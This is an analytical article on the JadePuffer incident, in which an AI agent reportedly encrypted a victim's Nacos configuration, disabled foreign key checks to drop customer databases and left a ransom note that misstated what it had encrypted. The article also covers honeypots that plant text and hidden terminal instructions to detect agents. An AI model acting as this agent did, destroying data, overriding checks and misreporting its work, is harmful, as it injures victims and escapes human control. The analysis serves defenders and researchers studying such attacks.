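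The encrypted copy also looks intact. MySQL's encryption function produces raw bytes, and Oracle, MySQL's developer, warns in the *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5* that storing these in an ordinary text column can alter them. The agent's code avoided this by converting the bytes to Base64 text, so anyone with the key should be able to restore the contents. Without the key, the owner could see each setting's name but not its value.

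### What the loss does to programs

Programs that are already running have their settings in memory, so deleting the copies in Nacos may not stop them immediately. When a program restarts, or the organisation starts more copies of it to handle extra work, the program tries to load settings that no longer exist. Depending on how its developers wrote it, it may then fail to start or use built-in values that are wrong for that system.

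The table of earlier versions would have been the easiest way to undo the damage, since it lets an administrator return a setting to an older value. With both tables gone and no backup, staff would have to work out each program's settings again. Some of these might survive in the memory of running programs or in files on their machines, which is a reason not to restart everything after such an attack.

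*Sysdig Calls JadePuffer the First Documented Agentic Ransomware Attack*, a post by the backup software vendor Commvault, places the "real damage" in configuration and control systems. That fairly describes the loss of the Nacos settings, but the owner may have cared more about the customer databases that the agent tried to delete next. Clark doesn't report what happened to the owner's programs.

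### The key and the cipher

The agent's code made the key from two version 4 UUIDs, a common type of random identifier. Each has 128 bits, but the format fixes six of them, which leaves 122 random bits. Together they gave 32 bytes with 244 random bits. The code converted these bytes to 44 characters of Base64 text and passed that text to MySQL as the key.

In the ransom note, the agent claimed to have used AES-256, the version of the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit key. Clark points out that MySQL uses a 128-bit key unless someone has reconfigured it, so the note "may overstate the algorithm". Oracle confirms that default, and the agent's command strengthens Clark's case. MySQL uses ECB mode by default. Every other mode needs an extra input, the initialization vector, and MySQL returns an error if a command leaves it out. The agent's command left it out, so if the encryption worked,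 the server must have been using ECB.

An owner could have chosen ECB with a 256-bit key, but this would be an odd choice. MySQL's *Block Encryption Mode Configuration* recommends a 256-bit key with CBC, which needs the extra input, and the agent's command would have failed on a server configured that way. The agent therefore almost certainly used AES-128. The 32 bytes it generated are the right length for an AES-256 key, which may be where the claim in the note came from.

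AES-128 takes a 16-byte key, so the agent's 44-character key was too long. Oracle states only that MySQL returns a warning in this case. Apache Doris, another database, has its own version of the function, and its manual page *AES_ENCRYPT* describes how that version shortens a long key. The function wraps the extra bytes around to the start and combines them with the earlier ones using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

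If MySQL does the same, at most 112 of the resulting key's 128 bits could vary, because the first bit of every Base64 character's eight-bit code is zero and XOR leaves it zero. This weakens the key but makes no practical difference, because a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would still need more than a trillion years to try them all.

Another weakness is that ECB encrypts each 16-byte AES block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output. A post on the MySQL developer blog shows this with a picture of a penguin that is still recognisable after encryption. MySQL's developers kept ECB as the default so that older programs would keep working.

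This could have helped the owner slightly. Configuration files often repeat the same lines, so an owner with an unencrypted copy of one setting could look for its encrypted blocks in other settings and fill in the matching parts. This would work only where the repeated text lined up with the 16-byte blocks in the same way. The method would not reveal the key, and it would rarely uncover a password that appeared in only one place.

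### Whether the settings are recoverable

Clark concludes that the victim cannot recover the settings even by paying, because the code printed the key but "never persisted or transmitted" it. No command in the published code saves the key to a file or sends it to one of the attacker's servers, but the key did leave the program, both in the printed output and in the encryption command sent to MySQL.

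The printed key may have reached the operator. The agent's code also used Python's print command for the MinIO credentials, which did appear on JadePuffer's terminal. If the encryption payload returned its output the same way, the key appeared there too, among the results the language model read before writing its next payload. Software that runs agents often saves session transcripts, so the operator might have been able to find the key later.

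It is also possible that the key never reached the agent. In July, the agent used Langflow's error messages to retrieve results, which suggests that printed text was not always returned automatically.

Sysdig may also have the key, if it recorded the encryption payload's output as it evidently did with the MinIO credentials. It could then give the key to the database's owner. Clark does not mention this possibility.

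The agent also had to send the key to the database server, because MySQL did the encrypting. Oracle warns that such values cross the network as readable text unless the connection is encrypted, and the agent's published code does not request an encrypted connection. Anyone who recorded the traffic between the two servers might be able to read the key.

The database server's logs are another place to look for the encryption key, because Oracle warns that MySQL logs can contain such keys. MySQL can keep a general log of every command, a log of slow commands, and a binary log of changes to the data. According to its manual page on passwords in logs, MySQL hides passwords only in certain commands, such as those that create users. Van Eeden (2014) complained in *Prevent logging of encryption functions* that MySQL does not hide AES keys, and MySQL's staff marked the complaint as verified.

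If the owner had turned on the general log, it would probably contain the key. Many owners leave this log off because it grows quickly. The binary log is less likely to contain the key, because MySQL can record the rows that a command produces instead of the command. Oracle classifies commands that use the encryption function as unsafe to copy to other servers as text. The binary log might still contain readable copies of some settings that someone had added or edited recently enough. Clark does not report that the agent tried to delete any logs.

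An owner with a good backup would not need the key. Many ransomware groups try to destroy backups first, but the agent apparently controlled only MySQL, not the rest of the machine, so it had no obvious way to delete backup files. A second database server that continuously copied changes from this one would not have helped, because it would have copied the deletions too. Clark notes, in discussing AI models, that a backup returns an organisation only to the time of the backup. A month-old backup might contain nearly all of the Nacos settings, if they rarely changed, but it would lack the last month of customer records.

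These possibilities make "unrecoverable" too strong a word for the settings. The code did not save the key, and a victim would have been unwise to pay in the hope that the operator had it. But the published evidence does not show that every copy is gone.

### The deleted databases

A MySQL server can hold many databases, each containing a set of tables. After encrypting the settings, the agent began deleting whole databases, which takes one command per database. MySQL's *DROP DATABASE Statement* warns users to be very careful with this command because it deletes the database and every table in it.

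Clark describes the agent as "escalating from row-level deletion" to this stage. The published code deletes only the rows of the Nacos administrator account that the agent had created, so any earlier deletion of customer records would have to be in payloads that Clark did not publish.

In a comment in one payload, the agent described a list of databases as "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI stands for return on investment) and claimed that it had already backed up the data. The database names, which Clark partly hides, refer to customers, users, invitations and points, and the list also includes "cms" and "nacos-2.3.2". Another line of code printed a message that one database was the largest and that the agent should drop it too.

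The agent evidently ranked the databases by value, and it must have known or guessed their sizes. It is unclear from the comment what return the agent expected from deleting them. An attacker gains nothing from destroying a customer database unless there is a copy to sell back or the victim believes there is.

One of the deletions failed. Clark attributes this to a foreign key, a rule that links rows in one table to rows in another, such as each order to an existing customer. MySQL normally blocks the deletion of a table while a table in another database refers to it. The next payload turned off foreign key checks, repeated the command to delete the customer database, and turned the checks back on.

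This is a standard remedy, which MySQL's staff added to the manual in 2006 after a user reported the problem in *strange error when dropping schema, Foreign Key points into another schema*. It would very likely appear in a language model's training data. Clark argues that the fix required the agent to understand why the deletion had failed, but also writes that it failed "silently". If the agent received no error message, it may have noticed that the database was still there and guessed the reason. If it did receive one, the message would probably have pointed to the foreign key. Either way, the agent responded to this particular failure instead of trying the same thing again.

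The fix may not have worked, however. MySQL has a global value for this setting, which new connections adopt, and a separate value for each open connection. The published payload changed the global value and then tried to delete the database over the same connection. According to MySQL's manual, a global change doesn't affect connections that are already open, even the one that made it. MySQL should therefore have kept checking foreign keys on that connection, and the deletion should have failed again.

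The deletion could still have succeeded in several ways. Clark may have shortened the code and left out a new connection. The agent may already have deleted the other database, which would have removed the obstacle. Or the second attempt may have failed before the payload reached its last line, leaving the checks off for the next connection. The payload was written to print "OK" after the deletion, but Clark publishes only the code, not its output.

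On an older version of MySQL, even a failed command could have deleted some of the tables before MySQL reached the one it had to keep. A developer's note in another MySQL bug report, *Failed DROP DATABASE due FK constraint on master breaks slave*, describes a later fix that makes MySQL check for these links before it deletes any tables. Sysdig has not published which version this server ran.

The published material includes no reply from MySQL or later list of the remaining databases, so it doesn't directly confirm that any particular database is gone. The evidence is strongest for the loss of the original Nacos settings, because the agent returned two minutes after the encryption payload to add an exact count to its note. The other databases on the list are probably gone too, since a root user can normally delete any database that nothing else refers to. Clark reports a failure for only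 one of them, which suggests that the others raised no visible error. The deletion of the customer database is less certain.

### Ransomware or a wiper

A wiper is a program that destroys data instead of holding it for ransom. *Ransomware - JADEPUFFER*, an entry in the security company WatchGuard's ransomware catalogue, lists the attack as both ransomware and a wiper and calls it "effectively" a "wiper/pseudo-ransomware". Its reason, that the encryption algorithm makes recovery impossible, is wrong. Anyone with the key can decrypt AES-encrypted data, so any permanent loss of the settings would come from losing the key.

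The account from The Register that Slashdot quotes in *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack* wrongly attributes the loss of the encrypted data to the deletion of whole databases. The encryption and the deletion were separate acts. The agent put the encrypted settings in a new table inside the "nacos" database, which does not appear in the published part of the deletion list. No published command encrypted the databases on that list, so a victim who obtained the key could not use it to restore them.

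The attack therefore acted as a wiper on any database the agent deleted without a copy. It is less clear whether the operator wanted that. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* says that mass destruction "appears to have been the aim". Aaron Walton, the analyst whom Scholes quotes, thinks an unskilled operator let the model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key.

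Walton's explanation fits the code better. Someone who only wanted to destroy the settings could have just deleted them, but the agent first made an encrypted copy and printed the key that would open it. The operator's later program, ENCFORGE, also locks its keys so that the operator can recover them, which would be pointless for someone who never meant to offer decryption. The database deletions are harder to reconcile with extortion, unless the model was relying on its own unsupported comment that a backup existed.

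## The ransom demand and the consequences for the victim

The agent left its demand in a new table called README_RANSOM, in the same database as the encrypted settings. The table had one row with a message, a Bitcoin address and a contact email address at Proton Mail. In the message, the agent claimed to have encrypted customer data and personal information as well as all the Nacos settings. The text that Clark published, with two short passages hidden, contains no price or deadline.

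Clark quotes only one sentence from the second version of the note, the one with the exact count of settings, so it is unclear whether that version repeated the claim about customer data.

The published code doesn't support the ransom note's claim that the customer databases were encrypted, because they appear only in the later deletion commands. A victim who trusted the note might have paid for a key to customer records that were no longer on the server.

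Ransom notes in database tables are common. *All your (data)base are belong to us* (van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines 23,736 of them from 60,427 compromised database servers. In these attacks, the intruder logs in with a weak password or none, deletes the contents and demands money for their return. The security company Wiz gives README_TO_RECOVER as a typical table name, so the agent's choice was close to the usual pattern, although Clark found no earlier campaign that used exactly the same name.

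The encryption was less typical. Imperva, another security company, describes repeated extortion attempts on its decoy databases in which the attackers claimed to have stolen data, but none in which they encrypted it.

### The payment address

Clark identifies the Bitcoin address in the note as the standard example of a Pay-to-Script-Hash address in Bitcoin's developer documentation and source code. The address therefore appears many times in the text that language models learn from. Anyone who can meet the set of conditions that a Pay-to-Script-Hash address represents can spend the money sent there.

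Somebody can evidently spend the bitcoin sent to the address, because each deposit moves on to other accounts immediately, leaving a balance of zero. Public records show that the address has received about 46 bitcoin in total and has been involved in 737 transactions. Clark doesn't say how much arrived after the attack, so these totals are not evidence that anyone paid JadePuffer.

People who write documentation can prevent such payments by using example addresses with invalid checksums. A checksum is a few characters computed from the rest of a Bitcoin address, which wallet software uses to catch typing errors. The contributor fametrano (2026) points out in *BIP321* that one Bitcoin specification has an example with a deliberately wrong checksum, though newer examples in the same document do not. The address in the ransom note has a valid checksum, so a victim's wallet would have accepted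 it.

Clark offers two explanations for the wallet address. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who receives any payments. Or the operator may have given the agent the address of a wallet they controlled. The captured note would look the same in both cases. The operator's instructions to the agent might settle the question, but Sysdig never saw them.

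There are about 10^48 possible addresses of this type, so a newly created wallet would essentially never match the documentation's example by chance. For the second explanation to be true, the operator would have to be the person who already controlled that address, or be working with them. This is possible, but it is more likely that somebody or something copied the example. The model could have copied it, or the operator could have pasted it into the agent's instructions and never replaced it.

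Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) suggests that the operator deliberately chose the address as a placeholder that would convince a victim without being traceable to anyone involved. The article calls the address "permanently empty", but 46 bitcoin have passed through it. Forkast incorrectly reports that Sysdig thinks the model probably hallucinated the address. According to Clark's report, Sysdig cannot tell whether it did.

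### Whether anyone could have collected a ransom

The email address is more likely to have been real. It reappeared in July inside ENCFORGE, which would be odd if the model had made it up, although Sysdig had published it by then and anyone could have copied it.

The Bitcoin address would matter less if the mailbox worked. The published note didn't include a price, so a victim who wanted to pay would probably have had to write to the operator first, and the operator could have replied with an amount and a different wallet. Insurance Journal argued on 17 July that the attack "could never have paid out", partly because there was no sign that anyone was watching the mailbox. Three days later, Sysdig reported that the address had been reused.

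The same article suggests that the attack was a rehearsal and that the means of collecting money was left out deliberately. It compares the attack to NotPetya, which displayed a Bitcoin demand in 2017 but made recovery impossible, and which investigators concluded was a state operation disguised as crime. The article's main argument is that JadePuffer's attack was precise everywhere except in the part needed to get paid. But the agent made other mistakes, such as misdescribing what it had encrypted and probably naming the wrong cipher strength, so carelessness explains the omission at least as well as a plan does.

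### The claim that the data was backed up

The agent's comment about an existing backup included the address of the server that supposedly held it. Clark did not find that address anywhere else in the captured material.

Other statements from Clark sound more certain. The same report lists the machine as an "Exfil / staging server", and CyberScoop quotes Clark saying that a person set up "the staging server used for the stolen data". The report's label may follow the agent's comment, and "stolen data" might refer to the credentials the agent took from the first server. That theft is much better documented, but the credentials came from a different machine, possibly a decoy. Their theft is not evidence that anyone copied the customer databases.

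Sysdig's failure to find evidence that the databases were copied also does not rule out a copy. If the agent had copied them through the first server, Sysdig should have recorded the payloads that did it. But whoever had the root password before the agent used it could have copied everything directly from another machine, and Sysdig would have seen nothing. The operator might then have told the agent that a backup existed. There is no sign that this happened.

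Attackers have often falsely claimed to have copied their victims' data. In February 2017, an attacker guessed the root passwords of MySQL servers and left notes claiming that the victims' databases were backed up, according to Security Affairs. Ziv (2017), who analysed the attacks for the security company Guardicore, found no evidence of copying. Imperva found notes claiming theft on its decoys, but its logs showed that the intruder had read only a small part of the data, probably as a sample to show the victim. A model that had learned from accounts of these attacks could easily have repeated the claim.

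However, the agent's claim doesn't look like a bluff aimed at the victim. It was a comment in Python code that ran on the first server, so it never reached the database server. The published ransom note contains no mention of theft and no threat to publish anything. The victim would probably have learned of the claim only from Sysdig, if at all.

### Whether paying would have helped

Paying the ransom would probably have restored nothing. Money sent to the address in the note would most likely have gone to someone other than the operator. Even if the victim had reached the operator by email, the operator would have needed a surviving copy of the key to unlock the settings and a copy of the deleted databases to return them. That copy of the databases may never have existed.

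Ziv advised victims of the 2017 attacks to check, before paying, that the attacker held their data and could restore it. JadePuffer's victim could have sent one encrypted setting and asked for its contents, and separately asked for specific records from a deleted database. The victim would have needed to choose those records. Wiz reports that attackers typically copy a small sample before deleting the rest, so a few rows chosen by the attacker would not show that a full copy existed.

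If UK law applied, paying the ransom would not have improved the victim's standing with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The law firm BCLP says the ICO gives credit to organisations that work out what happened, learn from it and report it where appropriate.

### Whom the victim would have to tell

Sysdig has not disclosed where the victim is, so outsiders can't tell which notification rules apply. In the UK, even a temporary loss of access to personal data is a personal data breach, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's summary of the ICO's *Ransomware and data protection compliance*. Deleting a customer database would therefore count as a breach there, whether or not the attacker's unverified claim to have kept a copy was true.

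Not every breach has to be reported. The organisation must assess the risk to the people whose data is involved, and evidence of theft is an important part of that assessment. Birketts' *Information Commissioner and cyber security experts join forces* gives the example of an organisation that has adequate backups and is confident that no data has left its systems. Such an organisation may not need to report the breach, but it must still record its reasons. According to Slaughter and May, the ICO may ask for the logs behind the decision.

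Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI and the law*, a commentary on the JadePuffer case, that unauthorised access and destruction are notifiable on their own, whether or not the attacker took the data. As a general rule this goes further than the ICO's guidance, but under UK law they would probably be right about this victim, because the intruder had full access to databases whose names refer to customers and users. Sysdig's lack of evidence that data left would not be enough for the owner to be confident that none did. The owner would need its own records, such as how much data the database server sent out and to which addresses.

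The theft claim may make more difference to what the owner tells its customers. Customers whose details were stolen may need to watch for fraud, while those whose accounts were only deleted mainly need to know whether the accounts can be restored. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that loss of access can itself require an organisation to notify the people affected, so both groups may be entitled to be told about the attack.

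The owner would have little time to investigate before reporting the attack. *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, a guide for businesses, gives a 72-hour deadline for telling the ICO and advises organisations to make contact even if they don't yet have all the details. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) lists four business days for a US public company, counted from when it decides that an incident is material, and no more than 60 days from discovery for US healthcare organisations to tell the people affected. It also warns that an early decision is more likely to be wrong while claims such as the agent's remain unconfirmed. The safer course here would be to report the known access and deletion promptly, describe the theft as unconfirmed, and correct the report later if necessary.

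### What insurance might cover

Cyber insurance commonly covers ransom payments, lost business, system restoration, and investigation and legal costs, according to Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026). Artzt and deVadoss argue that ransom cover would have been useless here because there was no key to buy. The victim would have had to rely on cover for lost data and interrupted business.

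The attacker's use of an AI agent should not by itself have prevented an insurance claim. Morgan Lewis explains that policies often depend on terms such as "unauthorized access", which may not fit a loss caused by a company's own agent using permissions that the company gave it. JadePuffer's agent belonged to an outsider who had no right to use the root password, so the access was unauthorised in the ordinary sense, whether a person or a program issued the commands.

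An exclusion for AI could still leave the victim uninsured for some losses. Artzt and deVadoss report that since 1 January 2026 the standard general-liability form used in most of the United States has allowed insurers to exclude losses connected with generative AI, and they warn that companies harmed by outside attacks may be uninsured. General-liability insurance mainly covers claims that other people bring against a company, so such an exclusion would matter more for customer lawsuits than for the cost of rebuilding the databases. It is not known whether the victim had insurance, and if it did, coverage would depend on the wording of its policies.

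### What remains undisclosed

Sysdig has not published the victim's name, country or industry. There is also no public account of how long the victim's programs were unavailable, what the attack cost, or whether the victim had backups. Clark told CyberScoop in early July that Sysdig had not yet seen operations against other victims, but ManageEngine, a software vendor, cautions that Sysdig has not disclosed how many organisations the operator has hit.

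Nobody has reported that the victim contacted the operator or paid. Any payment to the address in the note would appear in Bitcoin's public records, but outsiders would struggle to tell it from the other deposits without knowing the ransom amount or payment date. If the operator had supplied a different wallet by email, outsiders would not know which address to check.

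## How much the AI did and how much a human did

In the first report, Clark concludes that "an autonomous agent" drove the attack, rather than a human operator or a fixed toolkit. Clark's evidence is the comments in the code that explain each step, the fast and specific corrections, a response to text planted on the target, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, and the number of payloads (more than 600).

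A person typing commands and a fixed toolkit are the easiest alternatives to rule out. Three others fit more of what Sysdig captured:

- A language model wrote the attack in advance as a script.
- A person worked with an AI assistant, pasting each result into a chat and sending the code that came back.
- An agent ran the attack, but a person approved each step.

An AI would have written the code in all of these cases. What differs is who decided what to do next.

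### Comments and corrections

Clark argues that people rarely write comments on throwaway commands, while language models do so by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the payloads. But code copied from an AI assistant or a script that a model wrote a month earlier would have similar comments.

The code includes a message from the agent that a certain database was the largest on this particular server, so whoever wrote the message already knew what the server held. This is evidence against a script written in advance, but it isn't decisive, because the operator probably already had the root password and could have listed the databases beforehand.

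The corrections are stronger evidence against a script. The agent repaired its new Nacos account, changed formats when MinIO answered in XML, gave up on forging a token, and turned off a check that had blocked a deletion. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, a report on a different intrusion in May, concedes that a script could also carry results from one step to the next if it had enough logic to read its own output. But to make these corrections, the script's author would have had to foresee every failure and prepare a separate response to each, which is hard to believe of an operator who overlooked the decryption key.

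The attack's speed is evidence against a person having run it through a chat assistant. During the Nacos takeover, each step came 11 to 19 seconds after the last. In that time, the person would have had to copy the result into the chat, wait for the model to write a program, encode the program and send it. Someone well practised might manage this once, but probably not four times in a row. Clark considers only a person who reads the error, finds the cause and writes the fix unaided, which is an easier case to rule out.

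The timing doesn't rule out a person who approved each step. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, and a user can grant it with a keypress in a second or two. An operator could have done that within these intervals, but could hardly have checked 15 lines of new code as well. Such a person would have decided very little, but could still have stopped the attack before the deletions.

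Besides looking for gaps in the timing, Morin would expect a person's changing prompts to show in successive versions of the scripts. Outsiders can't check the timing of most of the attack, because the only exact times Clark published cover 54 seconds. The report's only other timings are about eight minutes for the search for a way out of the database and two minutes between the first and second ransom notes.

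The total duration would be more informative. At the average pace of the Nacos sequence, 600 payloads would take about two and a quarter hours. A person relaying them through an assistant at two minutes each would need 20 hours. Clark writes that the payloads came in "a compressed window" but doesn't say how long it was or whether the count includes the sessions that took place weeks apart.

A gap in the timeline also wouldn't prove that a person was making the decisions. Morin describes the May intrusion as having "no hesitation between steps", but Clark's timeline shows 48 minutes between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud keys. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the keys from one set of tools to another, which a person may well have done by hand. Sysdig still counts that intrusion as the work of an agent, mainly because of what happened after the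 gap.

That later phase provides, in one respect, better evidence than anything published about JadePuffer that a person wasn't typing the commands. The intruder ran eight short sessions from six internet addresses in under two minutes, and one block of commands opened with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". Clark accepts that a person at a terminal could leave such a comment, but not while running the same operation from six addresses at that speed. Clark reports no parallel sessions of this kind in the JadePuffer attack.

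### The planted text

Researchers can detect language models by planting text for them to read. *Hunting for AI hackers*, for example, is a post about a decoy server built for this purpose. The server's reply to a command includes the sentence "The password is the name of the first U.S. president", and the researchers watch for anyone who tries the right name. A conventional bot ignores the sentence because it isn't programmed to interpret English.

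A person could also solve that riddle, so *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) combines planted prompts with an analysis of the attacker's timing. In about three months, the researchers' server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which they classed eight as possible AI agents.

Clark gives few details of the JadePuffer case. The first report does not describe the planted text, the agent's response or how quickly the agent reacted.

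The agent appeared to understand the planted text in sessions weeks apart. This is strong evidence against a script written in advance, because its author could not have known what Sysdig would plant. It is weaker evidence against a person with an AI assistant, since either could have understood the text. Clark words the claim carefully, contrasting understanding with a scanner's pattern matching and not mentioning a human reader.

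Sysdig had a better test in another case, an intrusion on 29 May. It used the planted marker described earlier and an instruction hidden in the control codes of the terminal, the text window where people type commands. A person looking at an ordinary terminal would not see that instruction. The intruder's software repeated it, which Clark took as confirmation that a program was reading the raw data. Clark does not say that the text JadePuffer's agent read was hidden in the same way, but if it was, that would be strong evidence against a person reading the screen.

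The planted text may also help show whether someone was approving the agent's steps. An attentive operator would probably have been suspicious of an odd message on a victim's server and stopped the agent from acting on it a second time. This suggests that nobody was watching closely, but the inference is weaker if the trap was hard to spot.

### The payment address

The Bitcoin address is almost no evidence of autonomy. Clark lists it among "four independent lines of evidence" but heads the paragraph about it "An unresolved payment-address question". If the model invented the payment details from its training data, that shows a model wrote the note, which the comments in the code already suggest. But a model could also have done this for a person who asked for a ransom note. If the operator supplied the address, it is not evidence of autonomy.

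Sysdig seems to have given it less weight later. When Clark restated the case on 20 July, the report listed the comments, the corrections and the planted text, but not the address or the number of payloads.

The combined evidence makes it very likely that an agent was writing new code in response to results. During the Nacos takeover, a person could have done little more than approve the agent's steps. An agent is still the best explanation for the rest of the attack, but the operator may have given occasional instructions that don't appear in the published record.

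### What Clark said the human did

On 6 July, CyberScoop published a fuller account of the operator's part. Clark said a human "set up and pointed the operation", provided the servers behind it and chose the victim. CyberScoop described a person as "still heavily involved". In the same interview, Clark said the model's decisions had driven the attack "end-to-end".

These statements are compatible if "end-to-end" means from the break-in to the ransom note. Morin later wrote that a human pointed the AI at a target and the AI did the rest. The first report had not described the human's part this way. It referred to an operator, but also to a "fully automated campaign", which many readers took to include the planning.

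The headlines varied in accuracy. On 3 July, The Next Web reported an attack "with no human at the keyboard", which agrees with Clark's account. Three days later, the same site published *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026), with a summary saying that the agent had planned the attack and that no human directed it. Clark's statements that day cast doubt on the claim about planning and contradict the claim that no human directed the attack. On 8 July, two days after those statements, the headline of *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) still described the attack as "run entirely by an LLM".

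Reference sites kept the stronger version of the claim. WatchGuard's catalogue and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor both state that JadePuffer acted "without human intervention". Clark's first report uses that phrase to describe the repair of the failed Nacos login, which is a far smaller claim.

### Who did what

The table shows who did what, as far as the evidence allows. Clark's statements about the human are partly inference, because Sysdig could not see the operator's side, but they are easy to believe. Someone had to obtain the attacker's servers, and a root password works only on particular machines, so whoever supplied it had probably already chosen the target.

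| Step | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Human | Clark's statement to CyberScoop |
| Providing the attacker's servers | Human | The same statement |
| Obtaining the root password | Probably a human | Press accounts of Clark's clarifications |
| Finding the first server and its flaw | Unknown | Morin credits the agent but gives no evidence |
| Planning the order of the attack | Unknown | Sysdig did not see the operator's instructions |
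| Breaking in through Langflow | Agent, according to Sysdig | A simple script could have sent the same request |
| Searching the first server and MinIO | Agent | Payloads that respond to earlier results |
| Installing the scheduled task | Agent | Captured command |
| Taking over Nacos | Agent | Timed corrections |
| Deciding to encrypt and demand money | Unknown | Sysdig did not see the operator's instructions |
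| Writing and running the encryption code | Agent | Captured code |
| Choosing which databases to delete | Probably the agent | Comments and messages in the code |
| Wording the ransom note | Probably the agent | Part of the encryption payload |
| Supplying the contact email address | Probably a human | The address reappeared in July |
| Supplying the Bitcoin address | Unknown | Clark leaves the question open |
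| Approving steps during the attack | Unknown | The timing allows it |

The biggest unknown is who planned the attack. If the operator told the agent only to extort money from the owner of a certain server, then the agent chose to take over Nacos, encrypt the settings and delete the databases. If the operator supplied those steps, the agent decided only how to carry them out. It would have needed to write code and fix errors either way, so its corrections don't show who chose the steps.

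The file that marked the cleanup as finished suggests the work had some structure. Clark interprets it as an agent finishing a task and "signaling readiness to proceed". If that is right, a controlling program with a list of stages, or a person who approved each stage, may have been waiting for the signal. But models routinely print such messages even when nothing is waiting for them, so the file isn't strong evidence for either.

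### Whether the operator was unskilled

In the post for Expel, Scholes quotes Aaron Walton's objection to how the name is used. Walton worries that people who forget the human operator will blame the AI instead, and will come to fear attacks that choose their own targets. The operator, unlike the model, "can be held accountable".

Walton thinks the unsaved key and the operator's failure to provide their own Bitcoin address both suggest an amateur. The second point assumes that the address came from the model, which Clark considers possible but unproven.

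Both mistakes are better evidence of poor supervision than of a lack of skill. An experienced criminal who started the agent and left it unattended would have left the same traces as a beginner who did not know what to check. The operator had also obtained a working root password and arranged the servers for the attack, which takes some competence or at least some money.

Sysdig's Clark drew a broader conclusion from the attack, telling CyberScoop that the skill needed to run a full ransomware operation had dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent". Clark adds in the report that an attacker who ran the agent on a stolen AI account would pay almost nothing. If Walton is right that the operator was an amateur, the attack supports this conclusion, because someone with little skill managed to destroy a production database. The attack is much weaker evidence for it if the operator was skilled.

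The attack also failed as extortion, or was at least badly prepared for it. It shows that someone can use an agent to do serious damage with well-known techniques, but it doesn't show that they could collect a ransom.

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, argues that the bottleneck has moved to preparation, because a human still had to choose the victim, set up servers and supply the password. It also cites Geoff McDonald, a Microsoft researcher who thinks AI could greatly increase the number of ransomware campaigns running at once. The size of that increase will depend partly on whether agents can also take over the preparation. No credential the agent found in the June attack is known to have opened another system.

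This attack is better evidence that AI reduces the skill attackers need than that it makes attacks extremely fast. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, told ITPro that defenders now have seconds, not hours, between the first sign of an attack and serious damage. The agent corrected a mistake in seconds, but it then spent about eight minutes looking for a way out of the database before it encrypted anything. An owner with a fast automatic response would have had time to cut the connection.

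### Which model the agent used

Nobody has publicly identified the model. CyberScoop reported that Sysdig had found evidence of "multiple models", then said the agent had accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Readers could easily conclude that the agent ran on those companies' models.

Clark later told TechCrunch that the agent had stolen the keys and that they didn't indicate what powered it, according to Silicon Canals. Of Sysdig's two reports, only the second says that the agent obtained such keys, and it doesn't say how many there were or whether they worked. Clark's correction removes the only published reason to think that several models took part, but it doesn't show that only one did.

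McDonald suggested on LinkedIn that the operator was probably using an open-weight model with its safety training removed. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer cannot monitor what they do with it or cut them off. According to Silicon Canals, McDonald suspected such a model because the safeguards on the leading companies' models had held up in tests that imitated attackers.

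This is plausible, and Morin also considers it possible that the model had no safeguards. Sysdig had recently found another attacker using a version without safeguards of Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight model, on a victim's server. But Morin reports that in June 2026 several attackers got ordinary models to write working attack code by presenting the request as a "capture the flag" contest, a legal hacking exercise. The operator could therefore have used a commercial model. Its provider might still have records of the session, though no provider has said so publicly.

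### Whether it was the first

Sysdig claims to have documented the first "agentic ransomware." The claim is about the combination, because earlier cases were either agentic or ransomware, or came close to being both.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to extort money from organisations over stolen data. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* summarises the case, which had at least 17 targets, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The AI helped the criminal carry out reconnaissance, steal credentials, break into networks, analyse the stolen data and write ransom notes.

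The same month, researchers at New York University published a working prototype of ransomware run by a language model. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains only instructions in ordinary language, from which a model writes the malicious code when the program runs. The researchers report that open-source models could carry out the whole attack cycle without human involvement, from examining the machine to writing a personalised demand. This was a research demonstration, not an attack on a victim.

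In Sysdig's own earlier case, on 10 May 2026, an agent used stolen credentials to reach an internal database and copied its contents in under two minutes. Clark called this the first intrusion Sysdig had captured that was driven by an AI agent, but limited the claim to what happened after the break-in. Clark described no encryption or ransom demand.

JadePuffer can still be called the first publicly documented attack on a production system in which an AI agent carried out the technical work from break-in to ransom note, including encryption. Criminals had already used AI extensively in a 2025 extortion campaign, and a model had already run ransomware in a laboratory. Encryption was a fairly small step beyond the 2025 campaign, since JadePuffer's agent did it with one short program. The more important difference is how continuously the agent seems to have worked, which is also the hardest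 part for outsiders to check.

### The lack of independent confirmation

Only Sysdig has published its own evidence that an agent ran this attack. WatchGuard acknowledges that most of what is known comes from Sysdig. The guests on the Microsoft podcast work for Sysdig, so it is not an independent source. Microsoft's work on the Azure intrusion concerns a different attack.

Sysdig has a commercial reason to prefer the more dramatic description. On 4 November 2026, it introduced a product called AI Defense, promoted as a way to "See, stop, and prove what agents do". Silicon Canals points out that companies selling protection against AI attacks benefit if people see JadePuffer as fully autonomous, and that AI companies benefit if people see it as a human crime with an automated middle. Sysdig's incentive is a reason to be cautious about phrases such as "fully automated", but it is not evidence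 that Sysdig misreported the payloads.

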